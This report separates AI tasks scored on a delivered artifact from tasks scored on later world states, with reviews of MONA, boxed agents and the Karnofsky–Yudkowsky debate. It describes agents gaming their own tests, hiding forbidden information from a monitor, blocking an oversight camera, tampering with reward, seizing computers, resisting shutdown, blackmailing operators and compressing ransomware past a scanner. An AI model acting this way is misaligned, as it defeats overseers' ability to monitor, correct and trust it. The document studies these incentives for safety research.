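# Output-specified and outcome-specified tasks for AI systems

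## What separates an output task from an outcome task

In an output-specified task, or output task, success depends on what the AI system hands over, such as a proof, a design, a computer program or a forecast. In an outcome-specified task, or outcome task, success depends on a later state of the world that the system's work helps bring about, such as a firm being profitable. AI safety researchers care about the difference because a system that works towards states of the world may have reasons to steer the world in ways nobody asked for. Restricting AI to output tasks seems to avoid this problem, provided that output tasks do limit those reasons and can supply what people want.

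Two requests in drug research can sound alike, and could even involve the same molecule, but have different conditions for success. A system fulfils "Design a molecule that binds this protein" when it writes down a structure that binds the protein tightly enough, which a chemist can check by testing a sample in the laboratory. It fulfils "Get a drug for this disease approved" only when a regulator approves the drug. Before then, somebody has to manufacture the compound, recruit patients, run trials and persuade officials that the benefits outweigh the harms.

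### A definition in three cases

The artifact, *a*, is the finished thing that the system hands over. The state of the world at the moment of judging is *w*, and *f* is the rule a grader (a person, program or procedure) uses to decide whether the task succeeded. The three-case definition below and the test that follows it are working tools devised for this report, not established terminology.

- Success is *f*(*a*). A mathematical proof is the plainest example: the grader reads the proof, or runs it through a checking program, and needs to know nothing about what has happened in the world since.
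- Success is *f*(*a*, *w*), and *a* does not influence *w*. The grader of a weather forecast has to look at the weather, but the rain falls or stays away regardless of the forecast.
- Success is *f*(*w*), and *w* depends on *a*. An owner who asks for a profitable firm looks at the accounts, and the business plan counts only through what it did to them.

Proofs and weather forecasts are output tasks, and the profitable firm is an outcome task. Designing the molecule is also an output task, because whether it binds depends on the protein's actual shape, which the design does not change. The weather-forecast case does not cover forecasts that alter what they predict, as a published warning of a bank run can. Tasks can also be mixed. If a sponsor grades a campaign speech partly on its wording and partly on the votes it wins, the speech is an outcome task to the extent that the votes count.

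You can usually tell an output task from an outcome task by asking whether the score would be the same if nobody acted on the artifact before it was graded. A proof is just as valid, and a forecast just as accurate, if nobody uses it, so producing either is an output task. A business plan creates no firm unless someone carries it out, so a task scored on the resulting firm is an outcome task.

Formal work on AI agents (systems that choose a series of actions, see the results and adjust) includes closely related cases. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, represents an agent's history as alternating actions and perceptions, ending with a perception. Jilk calls a standard of behaviour "consequence-independent" if changing that last perception never changes the verdict. This is close to *f*(*a*), except that Jilk's standard applies to actions rather than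 to a finished thing. Standards that do depend on consequences are much harder to apply, Jilk explains, because working back from acceptable consequences to acceptable actions requires a model of the world. The best models in physics allow only limited prediction, and those in psychology and sociology do far worse. In Jilk's example, engineers check a microprocessor against its specification, but that check does not control what people later use the chip to build.

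The relative of *f*(*w*) comes from *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*, which argues that AI systems capable of large-scale science will probably pursue unwanted goals. Its formal model of a consequentialist goal lets actions affect success only by way of the future state of the world. Anyone who knows the future state learns nothing more about success from hearing which actions led there:

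P(success | *w*, actions) = P(success | *w*)

The paper's looser label, "outcome-oriented", covers much more than outcome tasks. It applies whenever people have to specify a task by its result because they don't know the steps. Telling someone to bake a cake and work out the method is more outcome-oriented than giving them a recipe, and the paper includes the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem among its examples of work on the relevant scale. Under the three-case definition, though, a proof is still an output task, even if nobody knew in advance how to find it. So a task can require a long and resourceful search even when the grader looks only at the artifact. The paper also suggests a success criterion for curing cancer: a treatment that can remove all of a patient's cancer cells and leave the patient otherwise unharmed. As worded, this describes a property of a treatment, so it is closer to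 the molecule than to the approved drug, although nobody could confirm it without treating people.

### One design, two scores

Designing a bridge is an output task for an AI system if a panel of engineers scores the design from the drawings, because nothing that happens afterward affects the score. It becomes an outcome task if a city scores the same design by how well the bridge carries traffic after five years, because that score also depends on what contractors, inspectors and drivers do.

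Taken literally, the test would also exclude the molecule, since a chemist cannot measure a compound that no one has made. It is more sensible to apply the test by considering how much the builders' conduct affects the score. A chemist who follows a standard synthesis reveals a property that the structure already had, while a contractor who substitutes cheaper steel changes the result in a way the drawings did not specify. A wide range of cases falls between these two, and drawing a sharp line through it would be false precision.

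A research idea can be scored as a written proposal or after someone has carried it out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how much the two scores differ for ideas in language processing research. Some of the ideas came from human experts and others from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and expert reviewers had already scored them as proposals. Forty-three researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea, spending 103 hours on average, and expert reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale for effectiveness, the AI ideas fell from 6.00 as proposals to 4.13 as projects, while the human ideas fell only from 4.83 to 4.78. The AI ideas also fell significantly further than the human ideas on novelty, excitement and overall quality.

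That erased the lead the AI ideas had held as proposals. It is less clear whether the human ideas ended up ahead, because the final difference was not statistically significant when Si and colleagues counted each idea once. The later scores were still expert reviews, though of experimental results, so they measure outcomes much less directly than a drug approval or a set of accounts does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, so the size of the gap may be a poor guide to current systems. The more durable finding is that an idea's score as a proposal was mostly a weak predictor of its score as a project, so choosing between an output grader and an outcome grader can change which work ranks highest.

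### The grader, the training and the actions

The three-case definition depends only on what the grader looks at. It applies regardless of what developers trained the system on or what actions the system can take, though people discussing AI tasks often confuse these three things.

A 2022 post by Ought, a research organisation working on AI for reasoning, describes several ways to train a business decision advisor. One is to train it on business returns, so that it learns to recommend whatever looks good in hindsight. Another is to train it to imitate decisions that a human supervisor, helped by AI tools, considers good in advance. Both advisors only give advice, and the owner may judge either of them by the year's profit. Advising is therefore an outcome task in both cases, even though only the first advisor was trained on profit.

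Training can depend on real-world results to different degrees. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system to favour actions that raise the sum of present and later rewards, so a step gets credit for the later rewards it leads to. The risk is reward hacking, where a system earns high reward through behaviour its designers would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding each step only for its immediate result plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will prove. The overseer can consider effects as far ahead as they can foresee, but the estimate must not draw on what actually happened afterwards.

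Farquhar and colleagues list ways of producing that estimate, roughly from safest to least safe. The safest is for the overseer to ask whether the step would help if the overseer had to finish the job. Prediction markets and trial runs in a simulator are less safe. The least safe is to let the whole plan play out in the real world and reward the AI according to the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

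An experiment with loan applications shows that a small change in the basis for approval can move a task from output-specified towards outcome-specified. An agent summarised each application and then accepted or rejected it, while a monitor watched for references to the applicant's nationality, which in this set-up affected how the loan performed. When approval for the summary depended on a language model's opinion of it, the agent did not learn to pass nationality along in secret. The researchers then had a frozen model carry out the decision step and based approval on how the loan decision turned out. With this change, the agent learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries.

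Farquhar and colleagues say their method removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for multi-step reward hacks, but cannot guarantee that none will occur. A model might still pursue one because of a character it acquired elsewhere in training.

A request for an artifact places no limit on what an agent does while making it. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys 230 systems that build or revise an artifact over a series of steps and change course in response to what they observe. A software agent, for example, edits files, runs tests, reads the errors and edits again. The survey separates evidence about the delivered artifact from evidence about the trajectory, the actions and observations that led to it. The separation is needed because a grader who sees only the finished program cannot tell what the agent touched while writing it. The business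 advisor, by contrast, can only produce text but may still have an outcome task.

### Where the words come from

"Output" and "outcome" have a settled meaning in programme evaluation, the study of whether aid projects and public policies work. The *Glossary of Key Terms in Evaluation and Results-Based Management for Sustainable Development* (OECD and Islamic Development Bank, 2024; first edition 2002) defines outputs as the products, capital goods and services that result from an intervention, and outcomes as the short-term and medium-term effects of those outputs. If a project digs wells, the wells are outputs, and one outcome might be that households stop drinking from the river. According to a note in the glossary, outputs lie within the control of the team that carries out the project. The note on outcomes does not include this condition, and it mentions changes in how institutions and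 people behave.

The borrowing is inexact. OECD/IsDB count new knowledge and skills as outputs, so a nurse's new skills are an output of a training programme, whereas an artifact is always a finished thing that is handed over. A programme also normally has both outputs and outcomes, while the three-case definition depends on which of them decides whether a task succeeded.

### The clash with "outcome supervision"

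Machine learning also uses "outcome" in a sense that does not match the one used here. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compares ways of training language models on grade-school math problems. Outcome-based feedback depends only on the final answer, while process-based feedback depends on each step of the reasoning. In the simplest comparison, the two gave similar rates of wrong answers, 23.5 per cent for outcome-based training and 22.3 per cent for process-based. But among solutions with correct answers, 19.8 per cent of those from the model trained on final answers contained at least one reasoning error, compared with 11.4 per cent of those from the model trained on worked solutions. One solution reached the correct total of 12 face masks using the claim that "there are 2 days in a day".

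The influential paper *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) contrasts process supervision, which checks each step, with outcome supervision, which includes checking the final answer. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) and *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) draw the same contrast, so the vocabulary is still current. Marking a maths answer right or wrong with a program is therefore "outcome supervision" in machine learning, but under the three-case definition, producing that answer is an output task, a clear case of *f*(*a*).

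The machine-learning term "outcome-based" also covers outcome tasks. Uesato and colleagues extend it from reasoning steps to any sequence of actions. They describe feedback on a computer chip's layout as outcome-based when it comes from measures such as area, which is a property of the artifact. They also apply the term to an assistant that developers optimise for users' total satisfaction over repeated conversations. The assistant's score depends on its effect on users, and Uesato and colleagues warn that the assistant might shift people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

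The contrast between process and outcomes goes back to Ought's post, where it concerns whether to trust a system because it has performed well in the past or because each part of how it works makes sense. Ought's example of the latter is the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. The post places Eric Drexler's proposal for AI services with clearly defined roles somewhere between the two. Ought prefers process where feasible, because results are difficult or impossible to collect for a forecast that runs over decades, and because a system optimised for measured results will eventually have an incentive to game the measurements. But Ought acknowledges that in computer vision and language processing, systems trained end to end on results have replaced more structured ones. This distinction is different from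 the one between output and outcome tasks. For example, a thirty-year forecast can be an output task even though its results arrive too late to train on.

### Why the distinction matters

The reason for separating the two kinds of task is that a system that selects actions for their effects can have reasons to gain resources and resist interference, even when its task is harmless. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, describes consequentialist reasoning as doing X because one forecasts that X will lead to a preferred outcome Y. Very different Ys can call for the same X. A profitable firm and an approved drug are both easier to achieve with more money, computing power and influence, and harder to achieve for a system that someone has switched off. Goals that a system pursues only because they help with another goal, such as gaining money or staying switched on, are called instrumental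 goals. *Agent Incentives* (2021) gives a criterion for where incentives to pursue them can arise, using a diagram with an arrow for each causal influence. An agent making a single decision can have an incentive to control a variable only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to the agent's score. When the task is to make a firm profitable, customers, staff and bank balances all lie on such a path. When the task is to forecast the weather, the weather does not, because the forecast has no effect on it. However, the grader's verdict lies on such a path in every task, and the computers and data that an agent uses to make the artifact may too.

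## Whether an agent asked only for an artifact has reason to act on the world

An agent that needs computers to find a proof may have a reason to acquire more of them. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig give the standard example in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, once suggested that a machine designed to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The machine is asked only for a proof, but more computing power makes finding one more likely, and its goal includes no reason to leave those resources alone.

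### The broom and the cauldron

A goal easier than settling the Riemann hypothesis might still be unsafe. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* explains why, using the Disney cartoon in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the workshop. In Arbital's version, the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is at least 90 per cent full by 1 pm, and 0 otherwise. The goal involves one cauldron and has a deadline, and a few buckets of water seem to be enough for the maximum score.

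The broom still floods the workshop if it maximises expected utility, which means choosing the plan with the highest probability-weighted average score. Its camera may be faulty, or its memory of the last bucket may be wrong, so the probability it assigns to the cauldron being full never quite reaches 1. Each extra bucket raises that probability slightly. As long as its score includes no penalty for effort, the broom can always improve its expected score slightly by planning to do more work.

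Arbital's remedy is to have the broom accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. The broom can then carry out a reasonably reliable plan and stop. But flooding the workshop also meets that threshold, and the rule doesn't restrict what the broom does after 1 pm. A component of the system, such as one that tries to save as much memory as possible, could also have an unlimited goal of its own.

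### When extra computers are worth taking

The same reasoning can apply to a proof. In a hypothetical case, an agent maximises its expected score, where a correct proof scores 1 and a failure scores 0. It has a 0.6 chance of finding the proof on the computers its operators supply, and a 0.9 chance if it gets hold of extra ones.

The extra computers are worth 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 to the agent. If getting them costs *c*, measured in the same units, the agent takes them whenever *c* is below 0.3. There may also be a probability *q* that the operators catch the agent and stop its work before it finds a proof. The agent then goes after the computers when

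(1 − *q*) × 0.9 − *c* > 0.6

If the computers are free, this holds for any *q* below one third.

| Situation | Expected score with supplied computers | Expected score when going after extra ones | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computers are free | 0.60 | 0.90 | Takes them |
| They cost 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | Takes them |
| They cost 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Declines |
| Free, with a 25% chance of being caught | 0.60 | 0.675 | Takes them |
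| Free, with a 50% chance of being caught | 0.60 | 0.45 | Declines |
| Free, but they arrive after the score is final | 0.60 | 0.60 | Indifferent |

Most of these deterrents are fragile. If the proof scores 10 instead of 1, the extra computers are worth 3, and a loss of 0.4 no longer deters the agent. The risk of being caught deters it only while the operators are good at detection, and a more capable agent may be better at hiding.

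An acceptance threshold like the broom's can even backfire. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 0.5 chance of success has no reason to prefer or refuse the extra computers. If the threshold is raised to 0.8, the agent needs them, because no plan without them reaches that threshold.

The agent has a similar reason to stay switched on. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the operators will shut it down before it finishes, its chance of success on the supplied computers falls from 0.6 to 0.48. Preventing the shutdown would raise that chance by 0.12, even though the agent was asked only for a proof.

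In the last row of the table, the extra computers come too late to affect the score. The agent gains nothing by taking them, so any downside, however small, favors declining, and the operators don't have to guess how large a penalty would be enough.

### A proof that exists and a proof on the screen

Whether extra computers can arrive too late to help depends on the agent's goal. The goal might be for a correct proof to exist, or it might be a high score for whatever text is on a particular screen at five o'clock.

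An agent with the first goal has no deadline. If it fails today, it can spend years gathering computers or recruiting mathematicians, and if it succeeds, it can keep checking the proof for mistakes. This is the broom's problem again. The agent is pursuing a state of the world, *f*(*w*), although the person who gave it the job may only have wanted to read a proof.

An agent with the second goal gains nothing from computers that arrive at six o'clock, or from a proof that someone finds in another city, unless the text of that proof reaches the screen in time. But computers the agent can reach at two o'clock are still worth up to 0.3. A fixed channel and a deadline therefore remove the reasons to pursue long-term projects, but the agent still has a reason to use anything that could help before the deadline.

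### The boxed myopic agent

Physical isolation can remove the agent's remaining reason to act on the world. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent is "myopic", meaning it acts only to maximise reward in the current episode, the limited period over which its reward counts.

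1. The operator starts the episode and the door locks.
2. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. They repeat this for a fixed number of steps.
3. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step, and the episode ends before the door opens.
4. The operator leaves. Only now can the agent's text affect anything outside, and by this time the rewards for the episode are final.

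Extra computers outside the room are therefore useless to the agent, as in the last row of the table, and so are money, influence and allies. The agent can still do valuable work, because the operator can ask for a research proposal and take it out of the room.

This works only if the isolation is thorough. Cohen and colleagues describe a glass box for the operator, surrounded by a near-vacuum, two layers of concrete and a metal cage that blocks radio waves. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If sensors detect a leak in the vacuum, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the set-up. They think a country or a large company could afford this, and that it would be less hazardous for the operator than coal mining.

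The agent also has to learn how its surroundings work, so it compares many possible models of the world and plans with the most probable one. When it expects to learn a lot, it lets a human mentor choose the actions for a whole episode, and it does this less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

The agent could learn the wrong idea of what its reward is. The reward the operator enters has always matched the number stored in the computer's memory, so past experience cannot show which of the two the agent is maximising. If it plans to maximise the stored number, it may try to trick the operator into starting a process outside the room that later changes this number. The sealed room would then no longer remove the agent's reason to influence the world.

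Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favour models that need little memory during an episode. A model in which outside events can change the reward has to track those events as well as the room, which should take more memory than a model in which the outside world stands still until the door opens and is simulated only afterwards. A model that needs ℓ units of memory during an episode gets an initial weight proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1, so a smaller β penalises memory more heavily. As β approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually settles permanently on harmless models approaches 1.

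The result depends on four assumptions:

- No information leaves the room before the episode ends.
- The true workings of the world, and the mentor's true way of acting, are among the possibilities the agent considers from the beginning.
- Any highly accurate model in which the agent could gain by influencing the outside world needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

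The second assumption makes the agent impossible to build as described, because the agent would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives. Cohen and colleagues present the design as theory that might guide practical systems later. They offer a small check of the third assumption, using ten simulated control problems such as balancing a pole. Successful agents tended to use wider neural networks on problems with more variables. This support is weak, and Cohen and colleagues call it preliminary. Two of the problems had 24 variables each, yet the network for one was four times as wide as the network for the other.

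The guarantee also covers only the agent's eventual behavior. For the period before that, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

### MONA

Many useful jobs require an agent to act on real systems over many steps, which a sealed room rules out. The training method introduced earlier under the name MONA leaves the agent in contact with its surroundings and changes which results its training rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action at step *i* that maximises

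*r*ᵢ + the expected sum of later rewards

while MONA favours the action that maximises

*r*ᵢ + the overseer's approval of step *i*

The overseer approves steps based on their expected future effects, so the agent can still learn to take steps that help much later, provided the overseer can see in advance why they would.

In the proof example, the agent's first step might be to get more computers and its second to write the proof. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the first step gets credit for raising the chance of success by 0.3, regardless of how the agent got the computers. Under MONA, the step's only reward is the approval the overseer gives on seeing it. An overseer would probably approve of renting servers within a budget and disapprove of breaking into a university's machines. An agent trained with MONA can still learn to make ambitious plans if its overseer approves of them.

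Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general version using the path criterion from *Agent Incentives*. When an ordinary agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the present state and all later states and rewards, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state and the reward and approval for the present step. They also compare ordinary and MONA training in three small test environments.

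The language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned reward for valid and correct tests, regardless of how much of the problem they covered, and then for passing its own tests with a short program. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA agent wrote better programs despite earning a lower reward. The setting is rather artificial because the researchers had told the model to program badly at first to leave room for improvement.

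In the loan task described earlier, the agent saw only its own summary when it made the decision. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4. The ordinary agent averaged more, and its performance dropped sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities, so it must have been including nationality in its summaries.

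In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it, yet the ordinary agent still left nationality out of the summary and conveyed it indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding results can make an agent pass along forbidden information, but weaker evidence that the monitor caused it to hide what it was doing.

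In a simple grid world, an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after the first box. Ordinary agents learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as intended. MONA training also corrected an agent that began by blocking the camera every time, so it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

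MONA limits what an agent can achieve, because the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would have given it a poor score, so a MONA agent would be unlikely to learn it. If the overseer's judgement were perfect, a MONA agent could in theory match the best possible strategy. If the overseer's approval instead reflects how well an expert would do from each position, the agent does at least as well as that expert.

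A compromise is to let training take account of rewards a few steps ahead. In the grid world this tended to improve performance, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera.

### The grader is part of the world

An agent can raise *f*(*a*) by improving the artifact *a* or by changing *f*, the grader. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a reward function is an actual computer program, so an agent that maximises reward may have an incentive to alter the program or its output. If the reward function learns from human feedback, the agent can also gain by distorting the feedback. People can easily see how such tricks would raise a system's reward, and according to the paper there is no principled reason why an advanced learning system couldn't see this too.

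Every task has a grader, which is a serious objection to the idea that output tasks give an agent no reason to influence the world. For example, a chatbot trained on users' approval can get more of it by telling them what they want to hear.

Neither the sealed room nor MONA removes this incentive completely. Cohen and colleagues accept that their agent would aim to convince the operator, so its answer would be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell the difference. They suggest asking the agent in a later episode for the best argument against its own proposal, so that operators get better at judging proposals over time. They don't consider deception in the room dangerous, because the agent has no goals outside it and people can keep adjusting the system until it works. That seems too relaxed for some artifacts. If somebody builds a bridge from a convincing but faulty design,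 it can collapse even though the agent had no goals outside the room.

Cohen and colleagues take blackmail more seriously. The agent might threaten to damage the outside world unless the operator gives it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards because it doesn't care what happens there. They reply that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by going home and doing nothing. This defence works if the operator recognises the threat and keeps calm.

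MONA has a similar gap, since the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the present step. In the programming environment, for instance, the agent could cheat in a single step by writing a program that lists the expected answers to its tests. Farquhar and colleagues argue that cheating within one step is usually easier to catch than a scheme spread over several, and they recommend making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. They call this argument pragmatic, and it weakens as agents become more persuasive.

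The objection therefore succeeds, but the incentive it identifies is narrower than Minsky's. The boxed agent gains by influencing one person during one episode, and the MONA agent gains by influencing one judgement at a time. Neither gains from taking over the world's computers unless that could affect the grader before the score is final.

### What changes when the agent has internet access

An agent with a web browser can have such effects. Its first web request violates the first of the four assumptions behind the boxed agent, because the request sends information out of the room during the episode. The results can also come back before the score is final. The agent could rent servers, pay a freelancer or find the answer key, which puts it back in the first row of the table.

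The assumption about memory also fails, though less obviously. In the sealed room, an accurate model can represent the outside world as fixed during an episode. On the internet, web pages change and servers respond to what the agent sends them, so an accurate model has to track the outside world. Penalising memory therefore no longer favours models in which influencing that world is pointless.

Connecting the agent to a network also makes it harder to assume that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues keep theirs offline and use an operating system that has been mathematically proven correct. A connected agent may be able to reach the machine that stores its reward, or other systems it believes will help it pass. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face for this second reason during an evaluation.

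MONA's guarantee can hold even when an agent has internet access, because it doesn't depend on isolating the agent. But developers lose the guarantee if they train the agent on whether its finished program works, because the reward then depends on later results. The steps also have to be small. Farquhar and colleagues mention a single web request as a natural step size, but one request can rent a thousand servers or start a program that runs for days. They say a step should be safely smaller than anything that could do unacceptable harm, and that this may severely restrict highly capable systems.

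In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely on better monitoring for the time being and keep MONA for more capable systems or special cases. They also described how monitoring could fail. An agent trained to make money online might discover that it can send ransomware, malicious software that locks people's files until they pay. A scanner that checks outgoing code would probably catch it at first. But if developers penalize the agent in ordinary reinforcement learning whenever the scanner raises an alarm, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would have no reason to learn this, because compressing the code would not make the step look more useful to the overseer.

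## Whether a useful artifact can be made without planning its effects

The sealed room and MONA change what an agent gains by acting, but they do not restrict what it writes. Some artifacts are instructions for changing the world. A merger plan, for example, is only a text that its readers can reject, but writing a good one requires thinking about what the merger would cause.

### Google Maps as a model for AI

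Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that advanced AI could show people such plans without carrying them out. The argument, reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is part of a longer critique of the Singularity Institute, which worked on the dangers of advanced AI. Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores routes on things like distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings, and nothing in the program rewards tricking anyone into taking it.

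In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. The agent then carries out the action, while the tool explains it to the user, along with its likely results and the alternatives. Programmers can usually separate the calculation from the action, so they can leave the action out. If the tool would do better with more data, it recommends collecting some and explains why. Minsky's machine, built as a tool, would output a request for more computers and take no action to get them.

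Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, replied that most of the difficulty and much of the danger lie in the step that tools and agents share. To solve a problem that people have failed to solve, the program has to predict what each plan would cause and search through far more plans than it could check one by one. It still has to do both if the final command is deleted.

Yudkowsky also doubted that displaying a plan is simple. Suppose the tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody can confirm that the protein will fold as predicted. Programmers could demand plans that people understand, but then the tool has to predict how its words will affect a reader's beliefs. To show how this could go wrong, Yudkowsky borrowed an example in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool reports that death is certain and close.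 The patient believes it, loses the will to live and dies, so the disease is gone at no cost and the report turns out to be correct.

### Two ways to score a plan

A commenter on Karnofsky's reposted argument pointed out that the shared first step is ambiguous, because the program might predict either what happens if people carry out a plan or what happens if it displays the plan. The two predictions can favour different plans, as in this made-up case of an owner who profits only by carrying out a plan that works.

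| | Chance of profit if carried out | Chance the owner accepts it | Chance of profit if displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Plan B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 |

A planning tool shows the owner Plan A if it scores plans as if they had already been adopted. If it instead scores the effects of showing a plan, it shows Plan B, which is worse but easier to persuade the owner to adopt, and it would score even higher by exaggerating B's merits.

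Karnofsky's description fits the first kind of scoring, under which the tool has no reason to mislead the owner. Yudkowsky's point about search holds under both. Much depends on whether developers can achieve the first kind of scoring. Training a system on owners' approval or later profits pushes it towards the second.

### Ngo and Yudkowsky

The dispute resumed in September 2021, when Yudkowsky debated the AI researcher Richard Ngo in a series of online conversations. Ngo's best argument was that evolution made humans good at surviving and gaining status but did very little to make them good at science, while developers could train AI systems mainly to answer questions and solve scientific problems. Such systems might understand the world far better than people do before they became any good at seeking power over it.

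As some evidence for this, Ngo wrote in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* that programs had mastered chess, Go and protein folding with much less general ability than people once thought those problems required. He also suggested judging a particular case, such as an AI that designs microscopic machines, by how much extra reward the AI would get from modelling people compared with getting better at engineering. If it would get hardly any, training puts little pressure on it to learn manipulation.

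Yudkowsky answered that evolution rewarded humans for making stone axes and outwitting rivals, and that the resulting abilities turned out to be enough to build nuclear power plants, which evolution had never rewarded. He expected AI to generalize in the same way, so that a system that learns to drive red cars will be able to drive blue ones. When Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the problem and 1 per cent on manipulating the people involved, Yudkowsky replied that the 1 per cent could be lethal.

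He also argued that a DNA sequence has the same effects whether the AI sends it to a laboratory or a human retypes it into an email. In a comment on Ngo's written case, he said that an AI that only writes plans becomes an agent as soon as somebody adds a switch that connects its output to a motor.

The switch shows that turning a planner into an agent takes little work, but not that a planner would have any reason to flip the switch itself. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that a system that cared only about hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, though still dangerous, and that ordinary training might not produce one. Ngo's evidence is also limited, because chess has fixed rules and a protein has a definite shape. Success on such problems tells us rather little about plans that depend on how people respond.

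### A proof, a bridge and a business plan

Searching for a proof involves planning, because mathematicians prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. But the consequences that matter are mathematical, such as whether the theorem follows from a lemma, and a reader's reaction can't make an invalid step valid. Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, but much less so with one designing nanomachinery. An AI searching for a proof may still have a reason to take over computers while it works, but it doesn't need to consider how the proof will affect the world.

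A bridge designer needs a model of the physical world to predict how the steel will behave under wind and traffic, but doesn't need to predict how the drawings will affect the engineers who read them. Traffic does depend partly on how people respond to the design, because a new bridge attracts drivers who used to go another way. Engineers can mostly avoid having to predict this response by designing for a fixed load, such as heavy lorries standing nose to tail, that covers whatever the drivers decide to do.

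The business plan has no equivalent of a fixed load, because rivals may cut their prices, suppliers may raise theirs, and the investors who read the plan decide whether it goes ahead. A five-year plan also can't list every situation the firm will meet, so it has to leave some decisions for later. The AI that wrote the plan remains an adviser if a person makes those decisions, but it has recommended an agent if the plan calls for the owner to let an AI make them.

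Yudkowsky's argument applies most strongly here, because a system that can predict how customers will respond to a price can probably also predict how the owner will respond to a sentence in the plan. The system could still write the plan as conditional forecasts ("if you cut the price by a tenth, your main rival will probably follow") and leave the choice to the owner, but this helps only if the forecasts themselves are safe to ask for.

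### Forecasts that make themselves true

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts, even though forecasts look like the safest useful artifact after proofs. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call such predictions "performative" in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

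Their definitions compare a model with the data it produces. Write *L*(θ, θ′) for the average loss, or error, of model θ′ on the data that arise when people act on model θ. Then θ is:

- stable if *L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ, θ′) for every θ′, so that no other model would have predicted those data better;
- optimal if *L*(θ, θ) ≤ *L*(θ′, θ′) for every θ′, so that no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

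The most accurate forecast can be much less safe than another. In a hypothetical example, a regulator publishes the chance of a run for each of many similar banks. Depositors ignore forecasts below 20 per cent, and 5 per cent of the banks suffer a run anyway. When the forecast is 20 per cent or above, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and 99 per cent of the banks suffer a run. The error is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0.

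| Published forecast | Banks that suffer a run | Average squared error | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0475 | Yes |
| 15% | 5% | 0.0575 | No |
| 25% | 99% | 0.5575 | No |
| 99% | 99% | 0.0099 | Yes |

If the regulator first publishes 25 per cent, nearly every bank suffers a run. The regulator then concludes that it was too optimistic and publishes 99 per cent next time. It is right from then on, although it would have been just as right with 5 per cent.

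Worse, the 99 per cent forecast has the lowest error in the table, because near-certain events are easy to predict. A system that chose its forecasts for accuracy and knew how depositors react would cause the runs, so its forecasting would be an outcome task.

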